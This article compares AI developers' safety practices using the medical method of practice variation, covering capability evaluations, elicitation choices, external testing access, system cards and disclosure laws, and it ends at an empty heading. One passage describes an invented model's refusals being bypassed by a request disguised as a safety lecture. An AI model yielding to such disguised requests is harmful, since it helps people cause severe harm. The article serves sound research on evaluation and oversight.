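# Measuring variation in safety practices across AI developers as evidence of unsettled knowledge

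## Practice variation in medicine and the idea of applying it to AI developers

Health researchers use the term "practice variation" for differences in how practitioners handle similar cases. Since the 1970s, many of them have read large, unexplained differences between neighbouring districts as a sign that doctors lacked evidence about which treatment worked. Companies that build advanced AI models also differ in how they test a model for dangerous abilities and how they decide whether to release it. Whether those differences also point to missing knowledge depends on how the medical argument works. That argument took shape in a study of Vermont.

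### The Vermont study

In 1965 the United States Congress began funding regional programmes to spread new medical treatments, and the physician and epidemiologist John Wennberg became director of the programme for northern New England. His job was to plan for the health needs of Vermont. He told Brownlee (2003), for *The Overtreated American*, that he had expected to find large pockets of people getting too little care.

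According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022), John Wennberg and his colleague Alan Gittelsohn sorted Vermont's towns into 13 "hospital service areas" by the hospital each town's residents used most. To work out how much care the residents of each area received, they gathered hospital discharge records, surveys of hospitals and health agencies, and doctors' claims to Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people.

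Their rates were population-based, meaning that they divided the number of operations on an area's residents by the number of residents. This allows areas of different sizes to be compared. A hospital's count of operations doesn't show how many people might have had one. Wennberg (2006), in *Variations Among Regions and Hospitals in Managing Chronic Illness*, shows the calculation for a later study, in which 810 hip repairs among 100,000 insured people give a rate of 8.1 per 1,000.

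The rates differed widely, and tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils, became the standard example. In Stowe, 70 percent of children had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 20 percent in neighbouring Waterbury, according to Mahar's *Braveheart*. Children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have the operation as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. Brownlee gives wide ranges for other services too, from 30 to 141 per 10,000 people for dilation and curettage, a minor operation on the womb, and from 13 to 100 for nursing home admissions.

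Vermont suited this comparison because its people were so alike. Most were white and middle class, and the state was small and largely rural. This made it hard to explain the variation by saying that some districts were poorer or sicker than others. That explanation is even harder to defend because, as Brownlee notes, a single area could have a high rate for one procedure and a low rate for another, whereas general ill health ought to push most rates up together. Still, demographic similarity is an indirect control, since children in two towns with similar incomes may not have had equally many sore throats.

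The only pattern Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) found in *Small area variations in health care delivery* was that areas with more surgeons had more surgery and areas with more beds had more admissions. Age-adjusted death rates were not lower in the better-supplied areas. Wennberg and Gittelsohn concluded that there was "considerable uncertainty about the effectiveness" of both the total amount of health services and particular kinds. They did not claim to know which rate was right, and they thought too much care was as real a possibility as too little.

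The physician J. A. Glover had already reported similar gaps in 1938, in tonsillectomy figures for English and Welsh schoolchildren. Goodman (2019) reproduces the figures in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*. Surgeons had operated on 5.7 of every 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge. The yearly number of operations in England and Wales rose from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931, fell to 73,259 by 1934 and then rose again.

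Doctors of Glover's day disagreed openly about tonsillectomy. Dwyer-Hemmings (2018), in *'A Wicked Operation'?*, describes surgeons who removed tonsils to protect children from tuberculosis, others who would do it for bad breath, and opponents who thought the tonsils might guard against disease. This disagreement suggests that the profession lacked evidence. But Dwyer-Hemmings also points out that doctors commonly earned a fee for each operation, and that school medical inspections, which began in 1908, brought many more children to their notice. In this account, money and institutions did more to entrench the operation than medical theory did. Glover's figures could therefore reflect either a lack of evidence or the influence of money and institutions, and the same ambiguity has been present in the study of practice variation ever since.

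### From unexplained differences to missing evidence

Wennberg's favoured explanation, now known as the professional uncertainty hypothesis, is that unexplained practice variation arises because practitioners lack evidence about what works. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *modus operandi* (1984), reporting on Wennberg's research, gave the hypothesis in its strongest form, that the range of variation reflects the amount of uncertainty within the profession. The reasoning has four steps, and each depends on a premise that could be false.

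1. Two districts contain similar cases. The premise is that people who resemble each other in income, ethnicity and way of life also resemble each other in illness.
2. Doctors in the two districts treat those cases differently. The premise is that the records are accurate and that the gap is too large for chance to have produced it, which is harder to show when there are few districts to compare.
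3. Neither medical need nor the patients' preferences account for the difference. The premise is that researchers have thought of every good reason for treating people differently and have measured each one.
4. Therefore the doctors lack evidence about which treatment works. The premise is that doctors who had such evidence would follow it, and so come to act alike, whatever their fees, habits and supply of beds.

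Researchers call variation warranted when differences in the cases, or in the preferences of those affected, explain it, and unwarranted when they do not. Groenewoud, Westert and Boer (2023), in *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks*, observe that Wennberg's unwarranted variation is a residual category, whatever remains after a researcher subtracts the acceptable explanations. The effects of anything the researcher failed to measure are therefore counted as unwarranted and look like a fault in the doctors.

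Data from the Netherlands analyzed by Groenewoud and colleagues show how much of the apparent disagreement adjustment can remove. Euthanasia, as a share of all deaths, was more than 25 times as common in the municipalities with the highest rates as in those with the lowest. After adjustment for age, church attendance, political orientation, income, self-rated health and the number of available volunteers, it was still seven times as common. Richer municipalities had more euthanasia, and Groenewoud and colleagues ask whether that difference is acceptable. A researcher who adjusts for income therefore has to decide whether income is a good reason for the difference or part of the problem.

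Definitions also differ on whether variation caused by missing evidence counts as unwarranted, which matters even more for the inference. Groenewoud and colleagues cite Bojakovski, who calls variation unwarranted only where it persists despite compelling evidence or agreement about the best treatment. On that definition, variation that comes from missing evidence is not unwarranted, because nobody has departed from a known standard. Wennberg's broader usage covers both variation from missing evidence and variation from neglect of a known standard. Readers of any study of variation need to know which definition it uses, and Wennberg's suits a search for gaps in knowledge.

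For tonsillectomy, there is also evidence beyond the variation in rates that doctors were uncertain. Wennberg's 1974 report, *Vermont Surgery Study, 1969-1971*, called the operation a "widespread uncontrolled therapeutic experiment". Surgeons were performing it on over a million Americans a year, mostly children, and the profession had no controlled comparison to learn from. Mahar reports that in 1977 Wennberg pointed to a sample of California physicians in which the children of paediatricians had fewer tonsillectomies than the children of other doctors. Since these doctors were deciding as parents, a difference of medical opinion is a likelier explanation for the gap than fees.

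In 1984, a decade after Wennberg and Gittelsohn inferred a gap in the evidence, a randomised trial began to fill it. According to Goodman, the trial enrolled 91 children with severe recurrent throat infections, and those who had the operation had 1.2 fewer sore throats a year over three years than those who did not. The benefit was real but smaller than doctors had expected.

The trial did not end the variation. Goodman's figures for Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont in 2007–10 still show a fourfold difference between the highest and lowest areas. One reason may be that only about a tenth of the children whom doctors referred for surgery met the trial's strict entry rules, which left the question open for the rest. Habit and local supply may also keep practices different after evidence has arrived, and the rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also cannot show which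 rate is correct. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*, which reports a 6.5-fold range across Australia, states this limit for small-area studies in general.

### Three kinds of care

Wennberg attributed only some variation to ignorance. In a 1984 article that Mahar quotes, he wrote that some differences of opinion arise because information about outcomes is missing, while for other conditions the doctor's style of practice "appears unrelated to scientific controversies". His later work sorted medical services into three categories, and a difference in rates has a different meaning for each.

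Effective care is care with proven benefit and little risk, so nearly every eligible patient should receive it. His example is beta-blockers, drugs that save lives after a heart attack. In 2004, 96.2 percent of eligible patients in commercial health plans received them, compared with 84.8 percent in Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. Trials had already established that the drugs work, so the shortfall is a failure to act on knowledge. It is a direct counterexample to the premise that informed doctors come to act alike.

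Preference-sensitive care covers conditions with more than one reasonable treatment, each with its own benefits and harms. A woman with early breast cancer can usually choose to have either the tumour or the whole breast removed, and her life expectancy is about the same either way. Yet Wennberg found regions where almost nobody had the smaller operation and others where more than half of the women did. He traced this difference to the advice of local physicians. They had good evidence on survival, but did not know, or did not ask, what each woman wanted.

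Missing evidence can also contribute to variation in this group. When Wennberg's team asked doctors in Maine why prostate surgery rates differed so much, Bronner and Goodman recount, the team found two rival theories. Some doctors operated early to prevent worse problems later, while others operated to relieve symptoms and saw no need for surgery if the symptoms were mild. This was honest disagreement among informed experts, which researchers call equipoise, and further study could address it. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) reports that studies in the late 1980s found much more incontinence and sexual dysfunction after the operation than doctors had appreciated. Patients, on average, wanted fewer operations than they had been getting. The Maine case supports the uncertainty hypothesis more strongly than the Vermont figures do, because the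 researchers in Maine asked doctors for their reasons as well as comparing rates.

Supply-sensitive care is care whose frequency follows the local supply of beds, specialists and machines. Patients in Manhattan spent an average of 20.0 days in hospital during their last six months of life, compared with 10.6 days for patients in Rochester, in the same state. All of these patients died, so Wennberg thought it very unlikely that differences in illness explained the gap. Goodman and Goodman use heart failure to explain how supply affects care. When a patient gets worse, a doctor can adjust the treatment at home or admit the patient, and is more likely to admit if there are empty beds nearby, without noticing their influence. Clinical trials seldom test how often to admit patients or how soon to see them again. Doctors therefore lack evidence for these decisions too, but here what they do depends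 on the number of beds.

Wennberg used hip fracture as a baseline for all three kinds. The injury hurts, the patient cannot walk, an X-ray confirms the diagnosis, and nearly everyone goes to hospital. Admission rates for hip fracture therefore follow the number of fractures and are unrelated to the supply of beds. Rates of back surgery vary far more. The contrast strengthens his case because the regions and records are the same, yet the differences are much larger where doctors disagree than where they agree.

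### A model on its way to release

Here, a "developer" is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and releases advanced general-purpose AI models. Suppose one developer has just finished training Heron, a model that answers questions, writes software and plans laboratory work. Heron and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

The company has published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. For biological weapons, the framework sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company says further safeguards are required. Heron would cross it if it could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so the staff run a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. Their test has 200 questions about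 why laboratory procedures go wrong, and they decide to treat a score above 60 percent, the average for specialists, as a warning.

Heron's score depends on how the staff run the test. With one attempt per question and no tools, it answers 48 percent correctly. Its score rises to 71 percent when the staff let it search the scientific literature, take its most common answer out of ten attempts, and use a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers call these choices of tools, prompts, attempts and model versions "elicitation", because they serve to bring out a model's full ability. The line falls between Heron's two scores, so which side Heron lands on depends only on elicitation.

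Meanwhile, other people red-team Heron. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. A dozen testers spend two weeks on it and find that a request disguised as a safety lecture gets past Heron's refusals about once in 50 tries. Engineers fix the fault and the testers start again, repeating this until time runs out.

The next step is deployment gating, the rules and decisions that determine whether a model is released and with what safeguards. A committee reads the test results. It could hold Heron back or restrict it to customers the company has vetted, but it decides to release the model to everyone with a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology. On the day of release, the company publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. Some developers call this document a model card or a model report.

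Another developer with the same model could have done nearly all of this differently. It might have allowed one attempt per question or a hundred, tested only the version that refuses, hired outside testers for two months, or left the final decision to its chief executive. These are differences in practice in Wennberg's sense, and they resemble different kinds of care. The length of red-teaming resembles supply-sensitive care, since it probably depends on how many testers and how much time a company has. The choice between a filter and a restricted release resembles preference-sensitive care, because it trades wide access against risk. Elicitation is most like the tonsil problem, because which method brings out a model's full ability is a question of fact. If developers answer that question very differently, one possible reason is that none of them knows which method works best.

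### What carries over to AI developers

No published study appears to apply Wennberg's method directly to AI developers. Anyone who wants to do so has to combine the reasoning from medicine with records from the developers' own frameworks and system cards, and the two fit together poorly in some places.

Of these, need is the hardest to measure for AI models. In medicine, a researcher can, at least in principle, measure need separately from treatment, for example by examining the throats of children in two towns without removing anyone's tonsils. A model's need for safeguards depends on its dangerous abilities, which developers measure with the same evaluations whose differences are in question. If one company reports a low score and adds few safeguards, the model may lack dangerous abilities, or the test may have failed to detect them. An outsider who has only the two companies' documents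 cannot easily tell which.

Applying the idea to AI also splits the role of the patient. A sick child is both the case the doctor examines and the person who bears the result. In AI, the case is the model, but its users and the wider public bear the result, and no one asks for their consent before a release. This makes it hard to say when preferences would justify variation between developers, because the preferences most readily on record are the developers' own.

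| Element | In the medical studies | Nearest counterpart among AI developers | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, as the case | A child living in one of 13 areas | A model awaiting release | Partly. Models differ from one another in design and ability, and there are few of them |
| Patient, as the person affected | The same child, with parents who can refuse | Users and the public | No counterpart for individual consent |
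| Need | Illness, which others can examine | The model's dangerous abilities | Poorly. The evaluations under comparison also supply the measurement |
| Doctor | The physicians who serve an area | The staff who test the model and the people who decide on release | Partly. Both use judgement, but the developer also owns the model and earns money from it |
| Procedure | Tonsillectomy | One step, such as testing a version of the model that does not refuse | Well, if the documents describe the step clearly |
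| Rate | Operations per 10,000 residents | The share of a developer's releases that included the step | Poorly. With few releases, the answer is often a plain yes or no |
| Supply | Surgeons and beds per resident | Testers, computing power and time before release | Well in principle, though outsiders can seldom count them |
| Record | Hospital discharge records | System cards and safety frameworks | Partly. Each developer chooses what to include |
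| Outcome | Deaths, or later sore throats | Severe harm that a release caused or that a safeguard prevented | No usable counterpart. Such harm is rare, and nobody can directly observe a disaster that did not happen |

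## Choosing which decisions to compare and finding the records

Wennberg could compare tonsillectomy rates across Vermont's towns because a surgeon either removes a child's tonsils or leaves them in, and the hospital records the operation. Red-teaming, evaluation and gating are broader activities, and most large developers would say they do all of them. A comparison therefore has to break them into smaller decisions that companies can make differently and that are recorded in some document.

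### From broad activities to answerable questions

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve include measures to limit misuse after release and some form of accountability, so there is no variation to study at that level of detail.

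The thresholds differ in their wording. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerns help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, concerns help to a person with only introductory biology experience. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. Researchers can find these differences by asking whom the model must be able to help, and compared with what, rather than only whether a framework has a threshold.

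A useful question covers one decision about one release, and researchers fix its possible answers before they read the documents. "Not stated" is a possible answer to each of the ten examples below.

| Decision | Question about one release | Answers to record |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Did the company release the same version that went through the last dangerous capability tests? | Same; changed and described; changed and not described |
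| Refusals | Did testers use a version without training to refuse? | Yes; no, but with filters switched off; no |
| Attempts | How many attempts did the model get at each question, and how did they count? | A number and a rule, such as the most common of ten answers |
| Tools | Could the model search, run code or use other software during the test? | A list of tools |
| Red-teaming effort | How many hours did people spend attacking the model before release? | A number |
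| Outside access | What was the most that any outside tester could do with the model? | A level on a fixed scale |
| Outside time | How many working days did the longest outside test last? | A number |
| Trigger | What result, chosen before the test, would have called for more safeguards? | A number; a description; none |
| Internal use | Did outside tests finish before staff across the company began using the model? | Before; after; no outside tests |
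| Power to stop | Who can stop the release, and who can overrule that person? | Named roles |

Differences in some of these decisions are better evidence of missing knowledge than differences in others. Large differences in elicitation, which includes the attempts and tools a model is given, would fit Wennberg's argument best. Who may stop a release depends partly on how a company organises itself, so two well-informed companies could reasonably decide it differently.

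Researchers should also settle the list of decisions before they read the documents, because someone who chooses decisions while looking for differences will find a wider spread than someone who chose them blind. It would help to include a decision on which developers seem likely to agree, as Wennberg did with hip fractures. This could be whether a developer tests at all for its models' ability to help with biological weapons. If the records showed wide disagreement even there, the cause could be flaws in the records.

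Researchers also need to define "release." In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind said it had published a full safety report for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it regards as its most recent new flagship, and only a shorter model card for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who counts both models will find that Google's reporting varies between them. Counting only new flagships removes this variation but leaves out the later model.

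### Outside access as a defined variable

The phrase "external testing", for example, covers too much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides such testing into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

Testers can have three depths of access to the model itself. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers. They may also see the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters or use a version that wasn't trained to refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, testers can see and change all of the model's internal calculations.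 Depth matters because testers who can only send requests will try a tiny fraction of all possible requests, and may miss an ability that further training would reveal.

Charnock and colleagues then combine the three dimensions into access levels:

- Access Level 1 consists of black-box access, basic facts such as the topics in the training data, details of the safeguards, and at least 20 working days.
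- Access Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests, again with at least 20 working days.
- Access Level 3 adds white-box access, the make-up of the training data and the company's full internal test reports, with more than 20 working days.

The 20-day requirement comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, where 20 days is considered long enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the lowest level requires 20 days, so a one-week test doesn't qualify for any level, however deep the access was. It is therefore better to record the three dimensions separately and combine them later, if at all.

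The amount of variation a researcher finds also depends on how fine the scale is. The Future of Life Institute's survey let companies choose from five levels of technical access. OpenAI and Meta said they had given outsiders a model version without refusal training, while Google DeepMind said it had given them a version with the relevant filters switched off. These are different levels on the survey's scale, but both are black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms. The finer scale is more useful here because testers can miss what a model is able to do if it still refuses dangerous requests, even with its filters off.

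The survey's scale for time is less helpful. The European standard is 20 working days, or four weeks, but companies could choose "more than three weeks" or "more than five weeks". A company that chose the former could be on either side of the standard. The two companies whose answers appear in the published table both chose "more than two weeks", which presumably puts them below the standard. A researcher who had asked for the number of days could have compared the answers with any standard.

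### Promises, reports and practice

The records describe three things that are easy to confuse: what a developer promised to do, what it reported doing, and what it did. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, promises in its framework to test a version that does not refuse, and reports in the system card after the release that it did so. Its staff may have tested that version thoroughly, or they may have run half the questions on a copy from two months earlier, and perhaps a dozen employees know which.

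Wennberg's argument is about differences in practice. Differences between companies' promises show what they are willing to commit to, while differences between their reports reflect both what they did and what they chose to disclose. Hospital discharge records are also reports, but hospitals keep them for administration and payment, whereas a system card is a public document about a product that the company is trying to sell.

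A comparison of developers' promises needs to account for how firmly each one is worded. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", according to the excerpts in METR's comparison. OpenAI states that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Counting both as commitments would hide this difference.

Google's reply to the Future of Life Institute about the version it tested shows how reports can conflict. The company chose the fixed answer stating that it had changed the model after the final tests and had described all the changes in its documentation. In a comment, it added that the changes were "very minor fine-tuning changes" and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. A researcher with only the model card would have recorded "not stated", and one with only the fixed answer would have recorded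 "changed and described". The comment is the best evidence of the three, though it is still Google's own account.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Safety frameworks are the main record of promises. METR found nine elements that recur in them, although only three appear in all twelve.

| Element | What the company commits itself to | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
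| Security of model weights | Protecting the files that make up the model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limiting misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Holding back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stopping work on a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
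| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Testing at set points, such as before release | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating the policy | Revising it over time | 12 |

Elicitation is the least common element of the developers' frameworks. By METR's count, Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA don't commit to it in theirs. They may still elicit their models' abilities carefully without having promised to.

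METR quotes the relevant passages, so readers can check its classification, but it compared only the texts of the policies and did not investigate whether the companies followed them. The comparison dates from December 2025, and several of the policies have since changed. By mid-2026 Anthropic had moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.0, Google DeepMind had published version 3.1 of its framework, and Meta had replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Researchers therefore have to compare each release with the policy in force at the time, or they will mistake a change over time for a difference between companies.

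System cards are the main record of what developers report doing, and the closest equivalent to a hospital discharge record because each one covers a particular model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that there is no widely used standard for describing dangerous capability evaluations, and that companies often prepare the cards under intense commercial time pressure. Some developers have reported results only for a model with its safeguards in place, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

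### Surveys, indexes and outside testers

A survey can cover decisions that companies leave out of their system cards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent 35 questions to nine companies on 20 April 2026. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing and three about the use of models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

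Since every company received the same questions, the replies are easier to compare than system cards. OpenAI, for example, answered that outside tests finished after staff across the company had started using the model, while another company answered that its outside tests finished before that point. But the Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The companies that replied may also differ from those that did not. The four that did not reply received the four lowest grades in the Institute's index, although replying to the survey counts towards the grade.

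The published tables also contain errors. The answer listed for OpenAI about the version tested is identical to Google's, including its references to Gemini's model card, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown. The grading sheets describe Google DeepMind's framework as still being implemented, but Google called it fully implemented in its survey reply. The questions on outside testing begin with a list of models that names GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the companies answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone using the survey as data should check the individual replies and note which model each one concerns.

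Companies can also report under the Hiroshima process, a voluntary G7 scheme. Since February 2025 it has had a common questionnaire covering seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the submissions in full. The Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having submitted one. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, and the three Chinese companies in the index are based outside the G7. The reports describe a company's general practices, so they are more useful for finding out who is in charge than for finding out what happened with one model.

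The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, measures how much companies disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but part of the fall may be due to harder questions, since the researchers changed many of them. The index helps a researcher find which facts are public, but a low score is not evidence that a company's safety practices are poor.

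Outside testers' reports are valuable because these testers are the only people in this list who have used the models before release without working for the developer. But companies influence which reports appear. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but need its approval to publish pre-release results. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of outside findings and has the final say over them. A report can also be missing for practical reasons. According to OpenAI, METR did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was already working on a longer assessment with the company.

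*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem more generally. Developers usually grant assessors access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, in which assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For most of the ten decisions in the table, therefore, outsiders still cannot find out what developers actually do.

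The sources also cover different companies. METR's comparison includes twelve and the Institute's index includes nine, but only five appear in both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. xAI did not answer the survey, and Meta did not submit a report under the Hiroshima process. A researcher who requires a framework, a survey reply and a Hiroshima report for every company can therefore compare only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These three are unusually open, so other companies' practices could differ from theirs more than theirs differ from one another.

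### What the disclosure laws add

Until recently, all these documents were voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that ignores its own framework may therefore be breaking the law. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

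The law leaves much of the content to the companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government the power to check. This suits a study of variation, because if the law prescribed one test for everybody, agreement would show only that companies obey the law. However, a developer that can be penalised for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less or to word it more loosely, so differences between frameworks may reflect the caution of each company's lawyers.

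New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could eventually supply some of the missing information about outcomes, but they go to officials, and outsiders will probably see summaries at most.

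Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These audits would be the first regular source in which an outsider compares a developer's practice with its promises. But the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

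In the European Union, duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, and companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

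| Rules | In force in December 2026? | What the public can read | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Frameworks and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, due in January 2027 | Nothing yet under this law | Nothing yet under this law |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | No. Disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Nothing yet under this law | Nothing yet under this law |
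| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, since August 2025 | Summaries, in some cases | Full frameworks and model reports |

The laws have already complicated the records. In February 2026 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian and European rules, in addition to its existing voluntary policy. Someone looking for Anthropic's promise about a particular decision now has to read both documents, and could wrongly record "not stated" if they read only one.

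### Why silence is not absence

When a system card does not mention a step, the developer may have skipped it or done it without reporting it. The best evidence on how much developers leave out comes from STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts. STREAM covers tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions about chemistry or biology.

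STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat the test concerns, how the questions were written and marked, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores from people or other models, and how the results were interpreted. Some criteria are alternatives. A report has to describe the experts if experts marked the test, or the software if software marked it. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to any one test. The criteria measure only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test with a thorough write-up can satisfy more of them than an excellent test with a short one.

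Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts separately judged whether each criterion was satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and all three analysts then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three reports appeared before the standard, so unmet criteria do not show that the companies ignored it.

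Each report left out a lot. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of its 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another met 8 of 22. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The reports did better together, as 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. On a test of practical virology, for example, Google gave the margin of error but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the margin of error. Both are easy to report, so the difference probably comes more from habit than from disagreement about their value.

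In two cases, Reed and colleagues could show what the omissions concealed. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, although the human score on one test came from a harder version. In the o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the virology test with a single correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. When the test's makers later had both models pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had named the format it used, but readers could not have known that the easier format might be hiding an improvement.

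None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, which include an example question from the test, a full description of the elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. In its framework, OpenAI refers to "indicative thresholds" that it sets in advance, so it had such results in mind but left them out of its report.

The public record is thinnest on elicitation, where differences between developers would be the most informative about missing knowledge. This makes the gap in elicitation the most damaging for a study of practice variation. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold the details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. They recommend that such a company show the full details to an independent body, which could then publicly confirm that the methods were sound. That would reassure readers about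 the company's methods but would not let them compare those methods with another company's.

It is uncertain whether reporting has improved since 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but they did not measure this, and three reports from three months cannot show a trend. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and much broader figures, from about 100,000 published results of AI tests of every kind. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail that another researcher would need to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developer was less likely to include these details. Most of these tests are unrelated to safety, and there is no earlier data for comparison, but the figures give no sign that the problem has gone away.

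A developer's silence can also reflect the regulations it works under. Chinese developers publish few voluntary commitments, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that this is partly because Chinese regulation works through other channels, such as filings and security assessments before a service launches. A Chinese company with no published framework may have given its regulator a good deal of information.

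For these reasons a researcher should keep "not stated" separate from "no", and show how much the result depends on how the "not stated" cases are counted. For example, the Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version they tested. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had, and Google DeepMind said it had not. OpenAI's answer is lost to the printing error, and four companies did not reply. So between three and eight of the nine companies released the version they tested, or 33 to 89 percent. Reporting only the 75 percent from the four usable answers would leave out that uncertainty.

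## Scoring the documents so that two readers agree

Someone has to turn the sentences in each document into answers for the list of decisions, and careful readers can interpret the same sentence differently. Suppose the system card for Heron, the invented model, includes the line "We ran most of our biology tests on a version without refusal training." One reader might record "yes" for the question about refusals, while another records "no" because the company didn't run all of the tests on that version. If a study used one of these readers for Heron and the other for a rival model, it could report a difference in practice that came only from the readers.

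### From a sentence to an answer

Social scientists call this work coding and the readers coders. A careful procedure has six steps.

1. **Write the criterion.** It needs a rule for awkward cases as well as a question. For Heron, the rule could be that "yes" means every biology test and "partly" means anything less.
2. **Fix the evidence.** The researcher decides beforehand which documents count, and up to what date. If one coder reads only system cards and another also reads company blogs, they are coding different things.
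3. **Score independently.** At least two coders read every document without seeing each other's answers.
4. **Measure agreement.** This has to happen before the coders talk, because afterwards the figure shows only that they managed to settle their differences.
5. **Resolve disputes.** Some turn out to be slips. Others come from an ambiguous criterion, and then the researcher has to rewrite it and have the coders score all the documents again, including those they agreed on.
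6. **Publish the reasons.** Readers need the final answer, the passage behind it and, ideally, each coder's original answer.

### A checklist and a panel

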